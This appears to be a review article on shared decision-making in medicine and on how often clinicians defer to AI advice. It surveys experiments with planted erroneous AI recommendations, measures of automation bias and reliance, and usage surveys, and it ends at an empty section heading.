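# Shared decision-making between clinicians, patients and AI systems, and the risk of deference to model outputs

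## What does a shared decision require, and where does AI enter it?

In shared decision-making, a clinician and a patient compare the reasonable medical options and choose according to what the patient prefers once informed. Policymakers in Britain and the United States have promoted it for years, but many clinicians still find it hard to do. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now reads scans, estimates risks, ranks treatments and answers clinical questions in fluent prose, and much of its output reaches the patient through the clinician. The clinician may weigh that output against everything else known about the patient, or may defer to it, adopting it simply because the software produced it. Deference can be sensible when the software is good, but it can also pass an error on to the patient, or settle a choice that belonged to the patient before anyone has asked what the patient wants.

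### From paternalism to a shared choice

For many decades, the doctor decided and the patient went along. *What do we mean by partnership in making decisions about treatment?* (Charles, Whelan and Gafni, 1999) names several pressures that weakened this paternalism: consumerism, the women's movement and its challenge to medical authority, new laws on patients' rights, and the finding that doctors in different areas treated similar patients differently. The Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Preference-sensitive care*, a briefing from US researchers who map such differences, describes an early case. In the 1930s, the British paediatrician J. Alison Glover found roughly tenfold differences in tonsillectomy rates between school districts. In one district, the rate fell by a factor of ten within a year after a new school health officer took over, though the children's need for surgery had presumably not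 changed.

Informed consent was the first correction. *AI and shared decision-making*, a systematic review (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues, 2026), dates the shift to 1964, when the Declaration of Helsinki, an ethical code for research on human subjects, recognised consent as a core principle. Legislators later made it a legal duty in ordinary care. Consent requires that the patient receive adequate information and agree voluntarily. But a clinician can meet that requirement and still choose alone, by explaining one proposal properly and asking the patient to accept it.

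In 1982, a US presidential commission on medical ethics proposed sharing the decision itself. The term was still loosely defined fifteen years later, when *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter* (Charles, Gafni and Whelan, 1997) set out four characteristics: at least two people take part, the physician and the patient; both share information; both take steps to build a consensus about the preferred treatment; and they agree on the treatment to implement. The paper focuses on life-threatening illnesses with several possible treatments and uncertain outcomes. The third characteristic is the main one that distinguishes a shared decision from consent, because a patient who assents to a finished proposal has not built a consensus with anyone.

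*Decision-making in the physician-patient encounter* places the shared model of decision-making between the paternalistic model and an "informed" one, in which the clinician supplies the facts and the patient decides alone. Real consultations often fall between these models and can move from one to another as the conversation goes on.

*Shared Decision Making* (Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues, 2012) tries to make this practical for a short appointment, with three steps that a clinician can remember. In "choice talk", the clinician makes sure the patient knows that reasonable options exist. In "option talk", the clinician describes those options in more detail, and in "decision talk", helps the patient work out what matters and decide. The steps are meant to move the patient from an initial preference, which may be based on very little, to an informed one.

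Five years later a partly different team revised the model after consulting 19 experts, 153 members of professional and patient networks, and 316 doctors in six specialties. In the new version, which Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, describe, "team talk" replaces choice talk. Patients who learn that they have a choice sometimes fear that the doctor is leaving them alone with it, so the clinician now begins by offering support and asking about the patient's goals. Each step comes with a sample phrase:

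- Team talk: "Let's work as a team to make a decision that suits you best."
- Option talk: "Let's compare the possible options."
- Decision talk: "Tell me what matters most to you for this decision."

Clinicians and patients can return to earlier steps or spread the steps over several visits. Only seven of the 153 network respondents who helped shape them described themselves as patients, and 59% of the doctors thought the model could be helpful in clinical practice. The model is a teaching device that researchers and clinicians broadly accept, but the consultation did not test whether it improves care. The evidence is better for patient decision aids, which set out options, outcomes and probabilities and help patients clarify what matters to them. The 2012 paper cites 86 randomised trials in which patients gained knowledge, felt more confident in their decisions and took a more active part.

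A decision can be shared without the patient making the final choice. Some patients want to understand the options and then have the doctor choose, which Elwyn and colleagues consider compatible with shared decision-making. But a patient who says "you decide" is trusting a particular clinician's judgement, and it would be a stretch to read that as permission to hand the decision to software.

Practice often falls well short of these descriptions. Millenson's opinion column *As Shared Decision-Making Ails, AI May Save This Human Interaction* cites a 2025 article by 18 specialists who complain that many doctors still take "Let's do this option, sound OK?" for a shared decision. Some clinics will therefore be introducing AI where doctors have long been in the habit of deciding for the patient.

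### Which decisions turn on what the patient values

Some decisions leave little for clinician and patient to decide together. A person with a broken hip is in great pain, the diagnosis is plain, and surgeons everywhere repair the fracture. Other decisions are preference-sensitive, meaning that the options are all medically reasonable but people weigh their trade-offs differently. In early-stage breast cancer, for example, a surgeon can remove the whole breast (mastectomy) or only the tumour (lumpectomy), and clinical trials have found survival to be about the same. Lumpectomy spares the breast, but it can mean radiation or chemotherapy, and a risk that the cancer returns in the same place and requires more surgery. Whether that is worse than losing the breast is a question about the woman's life, and medical training gives the surgeon no special authority on it.

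Doctors' opinions have often settled such decisions anyway. According to the Dartmouth Atlas Project, 48% of older women with early breast cancer in Elyria, Ohio, had breast-sparing surgery in the early 1990s, compared with less than 12% in Columbus, Ohio, and 1% in Rapid City, South Dakota. The project considers it unlikely that women's preferences explain these differences. A reporter who visited Rapid City found that a single surgeon did nearly all the breast cancer operations there, strongly favoured mastectomy and did not offer his patients the alternative. In a Canadian study of people whose knees met the clinical criteria for surgery, only 14% said they wanted it. The data are old and the project advocates for a cause, but the gap between what doctors consider indicated and what informed patients choose is too wide for chance to explain.

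Preventive drugs raise the same kind of question. A computer model might put the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke at 12% for a patient in late middle age who has never had heart disease. If the model is right, about 12 of every 100 people with that score will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The patient is deciding whether to take a statin, a tablet that lowers cholesterol and so reduces the risk without removing it. The patient would take it every day for years while feeling well, and some people who take statins report side effects such as muscle pain. One person in this position might want any reduction on offer, while another would rather not take a daily pill for an illness that will probably never come. They can both understand the number correctly and still disagree about whether 12% is high enough to treat, because they weigh the benefits and burdens differently.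 Each will therefore set a different treatment threshold, the probability above which treating looks better than not treating.

### What appears on the clinician's screen

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information, risk estimates or recommendations. Older systems apply explicit if–then rules that a clinician can read. Newer ones use machine learning, which infers patterns from large datasets. Giorgetti and colleagues note that these newer systems usually predict better but give less insight into how they reach an answer. The form in which the software presents its answer matters most for the consultation, and four forms are common.

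An image classifier labels a picture, for example by marking a shadow on a chest X-ray as a possible cancer or a mole as benign. The label describes what is there now, and a biopsy can often show whether it is correct.

A risk score, like the 12% above, gives the probability of a future event. It is harder to check against a single patient, because neither having a heart attack nor staying well would prove a 12% estimate wrong. Checking whether the percentages are accurate requires outcomes from many patients.

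An AI system that ranks treatments, such as three drug regimens for a tumour, has to rank them by some outcome, and that outcome may not be the one that matters most to the patient. A list that puts the longest expected survival first can mislead someone who would give up some months of life for a better quality of life in the time left.

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, answer questions in free text. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* explains that a conventional prediction model estimates a class, probability or risk that its designers chose in advance, while an LLM composes text to fit the context and can take follow-up questions. An LLM's answer may combine a diagnosis, a probability and a recommendation, and give reasons for them, so the clinician reads a complete argument instead of the single finding a classifier would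 provide.

*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-assisted shared decision-making as a three-way encounter. The patient brings experience, goals, tolerance of risk and practical constraints; the clinician identifies suitable options and takes responsibility for the recommendation; the system organises data, estimates outcomes or ranks alternatives. The system can affect the decision without having intentions, because it changes what the patient and clinician see. Its output can also carry more authority than the evidence justifies when it appears as a precise number, a fluent paragraph or part of the official health record. The framework is a proposal that nobody has yet validated in clinics, and the related literature contains few experiments. Of the 78 studies in the review by Giorgetti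 and colleagues, 30 were conceptual papers and six were experimental.

### One number, from the screen to the patient

The software calculates the statin patient's score from the age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking status in their health record, using a formula that researchers derived from the histories of earlier patients. The screen then shows 12%, perhaps in red, perhaps with a line of text below it suggesting a statin.

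The clinician then has to judge the 12% estimate. Di Palma and colleagues say the clinician should check the inputs, the tool's intended purpose, what the output measures, the evidence and setting behind it, what it omits, and whether it fits the patient's history and examination. For this patient, the clinician can do much of this by asking a few questions. Was the blood pressure reading typical, or did the nurse take it just after the patient had been running? Does the 12% include strokes? Did a parent die young of a heart attack, and does the formula account for that? The clinician may still believe the 12% afterwards, or may have reason to think the true risk is lower or higher.

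The clinician then has to explain the number to the patient. The clinician might say that about 12 in 100 people with this score have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and that a statin would lower that figure somewhat. They might add that some people want that reduction while others prefer not to take a daily tablet, and then ask what matters to this patient. Or the clinician might say, "The computer has you at high risk, so I'm starting you on a statin, all right?" Both explanations pass on the same output, but the second leaves the patient little to do except object.

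Participation can fail at two points on this path, one of which is the clinician's check. If the blood pressure was entered incorrectly and the clinician has stopped judging the output, the patient may carefully weigh a risk estimate that is wrong for them, even though the conversation follows every step of the three-talk model.

The other is the moment before the patient speaks. A clinician can verify every input, rightly conclude that 12% is sound, and still treat the suggestion under the number as the decision. Nothing in the software's answer is false, but the clinician has let a prediction of what will happen replace the patient's preference about what to do. The surgeon in Rapid City closed off his patients' options without a computer, but a single default setting can narrow the conversation in every clinic that installs the software.

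The two failures need different remedies. Making clinicians think harder about a model's estimate protects the patient from a bad one, but does not by itself reopen the decision for discussion with the patient. Asking patients what they value does not correct an estimate that nobody checked.

### Deference, automation bias and appropriate reliance

AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare research and quality, describes the clinician's job as changing from making decisions to reviewing them. The clinician accepts, rejects or revises the software's diagnosis or draft letter instead of producing it from scratch, and is the last check before it reaches the patient. This arrangement depends on consistent review, and research on automation in other fields gives reasons to doubt that people review consistently. AHRQ mentions complacency, in which people monitor a reliable system poorly because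 it seldom fails, and automation bias, an over-reliance that grows under time pressure and heavy workload. The table gives the main terms, with invented clinical examples.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Adopting a system's output because the system gave it, in place of one's own assessment | A family doctor accepts the 12% without opening the record behind it |
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept automated output without adequate checking, even against contrary evidence | An emergency doctor accepts "no fracture" although the patient cannot put weight on the leg |
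| Error of commission | Acting on wrong advice | A doctor prescribes a dose that the software miscalculated |
| Error of omission | Missing something because the system did not flag it | A radiologist overlooks a small tumour that the software left unmarked |
| Appropriate reliance | Following advice when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when it is wrong | A dermatologist accepts a correct warning of melanoma and overrules a false one |
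| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Of the cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the clinician switched to the AI's answer | A radiologist corrects 15 of 20 such misreadings: 75% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Of the cases where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the clinician kept the right answer | The same radiologist holds firm in 6 of 10 such cases: 60% |

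Deference and automation bias are easily confused. Deference is something a clinician does, and it may be justified, as when a junior doctor with no training in reading retinal scans follows a well-tested program. Automation bias is a tendency to accept output with too little checking, and it can lead a clinician to defer when that is unwise.

Suppose the radiologist reads 100 scans and records her answer to each before seeing the software's. Both are right on 65 scans and both are wrong on 5. Only the software is right on 20, and only she is right on 10, so she gets 75 right alone and the software gets 85. If she switches to the software's answer on 15 of the 20, keeps her own on 6 of the 10, and leaves her other answers unchanged, her RAIR is 75%, her RSR is 60%, and she finishes with 65 + 15 + 6 = 86 right. If she had accepted every software answer, her RAIR would be 100%, her RSR zero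 and her total 85. If she had ignored the software, her RAIR would be zero, her RSR 100% and her total 75. Because a clinician can get a high value on either rate without weighing the software's advice, she has to score well on both to show that she can tell good advice from bad.

Both rates also require a record of the clinician's first answer and a correct answer to compare against. A study can arrange to record the first answer, but ordinary practice seldom does when the output is already on the screen. A researcher can check whether a clinician was right to accept a melanoma warning, but for the statin patient, the researcher can check only the risk estimate. Whether to take the tablet has no correct answer that an outsider could determine without asking the patient.

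### How many clinicians use AI, and for what

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of those who answered the question said they had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. That figure is a better guide to use than the 81% reported as AI use in the AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, because the survey labels the 81% "any awareness or use" and includes in it the 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offers.

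Clinicians use AI mostly for reading and writing. 39% use it to summarize medical research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024. 30% use it for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, and 28% for billing codes and visit notes. 17% use it for assistive diagnosis, up from 12%. These answers are self-reported and cover all kinds of AI, so they don't show how much of the use involves LLMs. Research summaries can also affect the patient's choice, because clinicians can only present options they know about. A treatment may never come up in the consultation if the summary omits it.

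British figures are more specific to LLMs. In *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*, a 2026 survey, 522 of 1,004 UK general practitioners (52%) said they used generative AI in clinical practice, roughly double the share a year earlier. Two-thirds of the users named ChatGPT. The most common purpose was writing letters (51% of users), followed by taking notes during the consultation (41%) and referrals (31%). Some GPs use tools that their practice has not vetted. In a separate poll of more than 2,100 GPs, RCGP's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*, 13% used tools that their practice provided, 11% used tools they had found themselves, and 4% used both.

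Purpose-built decision support seems rare by comparison, at least in rheumatology. Among 173 respondents to a British Society for Rheumatology survey, *Perceptions, knowledge and adoption of artificial intelligence in rheumatology*, 45% used ChatGPT, while 2% used AI-based clinical decision support and 2% used AI-based diagnostic tools. But clinicians can also use a general chatbot informally for decision support. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026) reports interviews with trainee general practitioners in Germany, who most often described using AI to suggest possible diagnoses in unclear cases. They also asked it about doses, drug comparisons and alternative treatments. The study is qualitative and doesn't measure how common this is, but these trainees were consulting AI as individuals, mostly outside any system their practice had set up.

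## How often do clinicians follow AI advice that is wrong?

Like the German trainees who put unclear cases to a chatbot, the 44 physicians in a randomised trial in Pakistan could decide when to ask and how far to believe the answer. Qazi and colleagues ran the trial from June to August 2025 and report it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, or short written cases, using conventional diagnostic resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted clinically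 significant errors for three of the six vignettes.

Three physicians who did not know the group assignments marked the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians being tested ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and in 76.1% with the planted errors.

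These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. Half of the recommendations in the error group were sound, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Those in the error group who didn't consult it never saw the planted errors.

The trial does not show whether the training helped, because everyone had taken the course. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, that there was no untrained comparison group. Twenty hours of training did not prevent the loss, but the loss might have been larger without it.

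The comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice, so the 14-point difference combines any benefit from correct advice with any harm from wrong advice. Separating the two requires measuring how clinicians perform without advice.

### Earlier experiments with scans and X-rays

Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues measured this in a study that JAMA published in December 2023. PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary, describes a randomised survey of hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. According to The Hospitalist, 457 clinicians took part, of whom 226 saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Each clinician read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure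 or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. According to Physician's Weekly, they saw two cases without AI, to establish a baseline, and six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the clinicians were right 73% of the time unaided, 75.9% with the standard model's predictions, and 61.7% with the biased model's. The gap between good and bad advice was about 14 points, close to the gap in Pakistan. Here, about 3 points came from good advice raising accuracy above the unaided level, and about 11 from bad advice lowering it. The gap in Pakistan may divide differently, because the tasks and the advice were different.

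Jabbour and colleagues also tested whether explaining the model's predictions would help clinicians notice the bias. With explanations, clinicians' accuracy was 77.4% with the standard model and 63.9% with the biased one, which was 2 points higher than with the biased model alone and not a statistically significant improvement. Two-thirds of participants did not know beforehand that an AI model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so many had no particular reason to look for it.

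The largest falls in accuracy on record come from breast imaging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

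Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was, an error that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

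The radiologists scored 79.7% when the AI showed them the right answer and 60 points lower when it showed them a wrong one. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with reading without AI. Unaided readers would plausibly have scored between the two figures, in which case the wrong advice lowered accuracy by less than 60 points. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean that the radiologist followed the AI, because BI-RADS has several categories and a reader can choose a different wrong one.

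A later eye-tracking study did compare each reader's performance with and without AI, though for errors of omission, in which the AI failed to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service who interpreted 60 examinations both ways. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The absence of a mark was apparently enough to shorten the search. However, ten readers is a very small sample, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

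The earliest of these experiments was larger and more useful for the debate over what such results mean. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis, which was inaccurate in two of the eight cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants were told that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the rest that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. Both were described as having a record of performing on par with experts in the field.

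Participants said whether they agreed with the diagnosis and, if not, gave another. Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both inaccurate diagnoses and 28% accepted both. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% accepted both. Everyone else accepted one and rejected one, so radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong diagnoses and the other physicians about 62%. Some of the physicians who accepted both still did well on the remaining cases, so physicians with good overall accuracy can still follow wrong advice.

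Labelling the advice as coming from an AI or from Dr. Johnson made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they relied on it about as much as on advice attributed to Dr. Johnson.

### Two recent studies that point in different directions

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that dermatologists shown AI opinions on skin lesions mostly kept their own, whether the software was right or wrong. This suggests that the X-ray and mammography results, in which specialists often followed wrong advice, do not hold for all specialists.

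The 223 dermatologists had an average of 15 years' experience. Each classified 24 sets of lesion images as benign or malignant, saw the software's advice, and then gave a final answer. In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the software's advice was right. The dermatologist switched to the right answer in 139 of these cases (a relative AI reliance of 10%). In 569 cases, the dermatologist's first answer was right and the software's advice was wrong. The dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 of these cases (a relative self-reliance of 86%) and switched to the wrong one in 82.

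The advice led the dermatologists to correct 139 diagnoses and to change 82 correct ones to wrong ones, a net gain of 57 in more than 5,000 decisions. That fits the one-point rise in accuracy that Küper and colleagues report. If they had adopted every suggestion, the dermatologists' accuracy would have risen by about 15 points, given how often the software was right where they were wrong. In this experiment, the dermatologists made far more errors by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice.

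The dermatologists' low switching rate looks more like a general reluctance to change an answer than like successful checking. When the software contradicted them, they changed their diagnosis in 10% of the cases where it was right and 14% of those where it was wrong. On the paper's overall measure of reliance, they did rely slightly more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but the effect size was very small (0.1).

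*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a very different pattern, based on a pilot study with 59 registered nurses and nine physicians. Each participant read 21 short cases of common adult complaints, each with a diagnosis and recommendation that ChatGPT had drafted. The recommendation was correct in ten cases and deliberately wrong in 11. Participants accepted or rejected it, rated how much they trusted it, and then learned whether it had been correct. They gained ten points for a good decision and lost ten for a bad one.

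The participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and about five-sixths of the correct ones, so they distinguished between the two to some degree. They also trusted the wrong recommendations less, rating them about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors.

Choudhury and colleagues caution that lower average trust does not show that the participants who accepted a wrong recommendation had recognised the error. Some may have distrusted it and rejected it, while others trusted it and accepted it. The results also call for caution because a commercial survey panel supplied the participants, nobody independently verified their credentials, and the study did not test whether nurses could have made these diagnoses alone.

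Even so, in both the pilot and the X-ray experiment, what clinicians said about an AI system poorly predicted what they did with its advice. Gaube's radiologists expressed less regard for the AI but still followed it. This is a problem for research because researchers usually rely on questionnaires. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies. Of the 57 that explicitly measured trust, 41 did so mainly through participants' own reports.

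### Why do the rates differ so much?

Three of these experiments yield something like a rate at which clinicians followed wrong advice, and it runs from 14% to 62%.

| Study | Participants | Answer before seeing the advice? | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 127 internal and emergency physicians | No | About 62% |
| Gaube and colleagues | 138 radiologists | No | About 50% |
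| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses, 9 physicians | No | 50% |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | Yes | 14% of cases in which their first answer was right |

An unknown part of the spread arises because the studies counted different things. The dermatologists' 14% covers only cases in which they had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. The other two studies didn't record a first answer. An emergency physician who would have missed a collapsed lung unaided, and who then agrees with advice that also misses it, therefore counts as having followed wrong advice. Some of the 62% must be people who would have been wrong without the advice, so the 14% isn't comparable with the figures from the other two studies.

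Clinicians may also behave differently if they answer before seeing the software's advice. Someone who has just called a mole benign may want to defend that judgement, while someone who sees the software's answer first may look for features that fit it. Gaube and colleagues suggest this second process as an explanation for their results. They note that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague's opinion, whereas software can show them its answer before they have looked.

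Expertise made a difference in most of the studies. Very experienced mammogram readers were less affected by wrong suggestions than novices, radiologists were less affected than emergency physicians, and more experienced dermatologists relied less on the software. But expertise can't explain all the variation in the results. The radiologists in the X-ray study were working in their own specialty and still accepted half of the wrong diagnoses.

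The form of the task may account for more. The dermatologists made a yes-or-no judgement about an image of a kind they see daily, and could check the software's answer against the same image. The nurses had a few lines of text and a ready-made diagnosis, with no patient to examine and nobody to ask. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had to combine symptoms, laboratory results and an X-ray. Nobody has given the same clinicians all of these tasks with the same AI error rate, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

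The nurse pilot offers little evidence that clinicians become more careful as errors become more common. Its participants accepted wrong recommendations about as often as Gaube's radiologists did, even though more than half of the recommendations they saw were wrong, compared with a quarter for the radiologists. The pilot's participants also learned after each case whether the recommendation had been wrong, and lost points for each mistake, while the radiologists received no such feedback. Trust fell over the session in one of the pilot's two sets of cases and stayed level in the other.

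Clinicians may also follow wrong advice because the system's earlier advice was correct. In the mammography experiment, ten correct suggestions in a row gave the radiologists reason to believe the next one, but without a group that began with errors, the size of this effect is unknown. The nurse pilot also opened with four correct recommendations. When the first wrong one arrived, 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it, which is below the average for the whole session. That is only one case out of 21, however, and the error may have been easy to spot. A more direct test varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review that describes the experiment briefly, reports that the order made no difference to whether physicians accepted the suggestions that followed. Early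 success may well build trust over months of use, but these short experiments have not shown that it explains their results.

### Automation bias, or the ordinary effect of bad advice?

Qazi and colleagues describe their finding as automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows only the ordinary effect of wrong information. Physicians also do worse when a human consultant gives them a mistaken opinion, so doing worse after wrong AI advice is not in itself evidence of a bias towards machines.

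The dispute is over how the trial defined its outcome. According to the registry entry, as Veeva reproduces it, a larger difference in scores between the groups indicates stronger automation bias. But a score can fall for more than one reason. Suppose a man is having a heart attack, but the chatbot attributes his chest pain to acid reflux and gives plausible reasons. One physician copies the diagnosis without looking at the blood results. Another goes through the results, weighs the chatbot's argument against them and is persuaded. Both physicians lose the same marks, although only the first shows automation bias.

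A third trial arm could test the objection from Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu that the effect comes from advice in general, not from AI in particular. In the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, both arms received advice from ChatGPT. The third would receive the same wrong recommendations, word for word, under a colleague's name. If physicians' performance fell as much with the colleague's name as with ChatGPT's, the objection would be right. A larger fall with ChatGPT's name would show that physicians defer more to a chatbot than to a colleague, and a smaller one would show that they defer less.

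Gaube and colleagues had already compared AI and human advice on chest X-rays, and their result supports the critics. Wrong advice harmed diagnoses to a similar degree whether it was attributed to an AI system (CHEST-AI) or a human (Dr. Johnson). Sánchez also concludes that this kind of over-reliance reflects how clinicians take advice under uncertainty and is not specific to machines.

The question is not settled. Each participant saw only two wrong diagnoses, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between advice labelled as coming from an AI and advice labelled as coming from a radiologist. The instructions also described the two as equally good, which removed one of the main reasons a clinician might prefer one to the other. A clinician who believes that a chatbot gives better medical advice than any colleague might defer to it more, and one who has seen it make up a reference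 might defer less. Gaube's participants also read a fixed list of findings, and their experiment predates chatbots that can answer follow-up questions and give reasons on request. Adding a third arm to a trial like the Pakistani one would be a fairly cheap way to test whether the finding carries over to these chatbots.

Automation bias in the strict sense requires too little checking, which researchers can observe directly. The eye-tracking study recorded where readers looked and found that they spent less time on the cancers the AI had left unmarked. This is more direct evidence of automation bias than a difference in scores. A similar study of written cases could record whether physicians opened the laboratory results or consulted another source before accepting the chatbot's diagnosis.

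If the critics are right that a human colleague could mislead a doctor just as easily, that changes the explanation of the problem more than its seriousness. A patient whose heart attack is missed is no better off if the wrong advice came from a person. Doctors also ask colleagues about only a few difficult cases, usually after forming some view of them, while software can advise on every case, often before the doctor has formed a view. A single flaw in the software can produce the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it.

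### From planted errors to ordinary care

These experiments cannot establish how often patients receive wrong treatment because a clinician followed an AI. That depends on how often the software is wrong and how often clinicians accept its errors. If clinicians accept half of the errors, an error rate of 2% affects 1 patient in 100, and an error rate of 30%, as in the mammography test set, affects 15. Researchers set the error rate themselves by planting errors, so that they can study how often clinicians accept them. Sánchez notes that the error rate in the mammography experiment was far above that of systems in clinical use.

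The acceptance rate in a 15-minute online study may not carry over to practice. Errors are rarer in practice and the day is longer, so clinicians may pay less attention. On the other hand, a real patient can add details, a nurse may object, and mistakes have consequences. Gaube and colleagues included cases that exploit known blind spots in reading chest X-rays, and the gap between good and bad advice was large on those cases. Errors that software makes by itself may be easier or harder to spot. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 randomised simulation, most randomised evidence on LLM support comes from static written cases or structured tasks, where clinicians do not have to gather the facts themselves.

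*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) reports a classroom study that did not plant errors in the AI's advice. In the study, 185 second-year medical students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted an AI chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups described the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They noticed that it had changed their minds but could not reliably tell whether the change was for the better. The students had not yet begun clinical training and worked on only one case, so the ratio of 65 to 26 can't be used as an estimate for doctors.

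Some evidence from live care comes from older software. Electrocardiogram machines have long interpreted heart rhythms automatically, and they sometimes wrongly report atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that doctors often treat with blood thinners. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted the mistaken reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. The acceptance rate is lower than in the X-ray experiment or the nurse pilot, but the errors clinicians missed could still cause harm, because blood thinners can cause serious bleeding. The same paper mentions an electronic prescribing system whose erroneous alerts led to an overall increase in prescribing errors.

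Error rates in real use can be as high as those planted in experiments, or higher. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. These error rates are higher than those the nurses faced. A clinician who sees one alert at a time has little chance of noticing the errors, because a false alarm looks like ordinary caution and a missed case produces no alert. The researchers measured the model's accuracy, not how often clinicians acted on false alerts or took the absence of an alert as reassurance.

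Trials in live care usually measure whether patients do better when clinicians have the software, and some results are good. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard practice of two radiologists reading each scan. If radiologists had been missing many cancers because the AI left them unmarked, more cancers should have caused symptoms before the next screening. The rate of these interval cancers was statistically no worse with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. These results are consistent with the eye-tracking study, because readers may well search less carefully where the AI marks nothing and still find more cancers overall if the software misses few and flags many that they would have overlooked.

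Such a trial shows the balance of good and bad effects but not how many errors clinicians followed. Other studies count how often clinicians accept or override recommendations. Strong and colleagues found some of these counts in their review, mostly in studies of treatment decisions. Six of the 26 treatment studies judged success by changes in clinicians' decisions or by the safety of those decisions, including whether clinicians accepted or overrode the advice. These counts don't show whether the advice was right. An override rate of 10% could mean that clinicians caught every error of a system that is wrong 10% of the time, or that they rejected only good advice and followed every error. To tell these apart, a hospital would need a record of the clinician's answer before the advice appeared, which hospitals seldom keep in ordinary practice, and later tests to show who was right.

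## What makes clinicians defer?

Counts of accepted and rejected recommendations also don't show why clinicians made those choices. A doctor late in a long shift may accept an AI system's diagnosis because there is no time to check it, because it was the first one on the screen, or because the system was trained on data from more patients than any doctor will see. These causes can act together, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

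### Attention and the cost of checking

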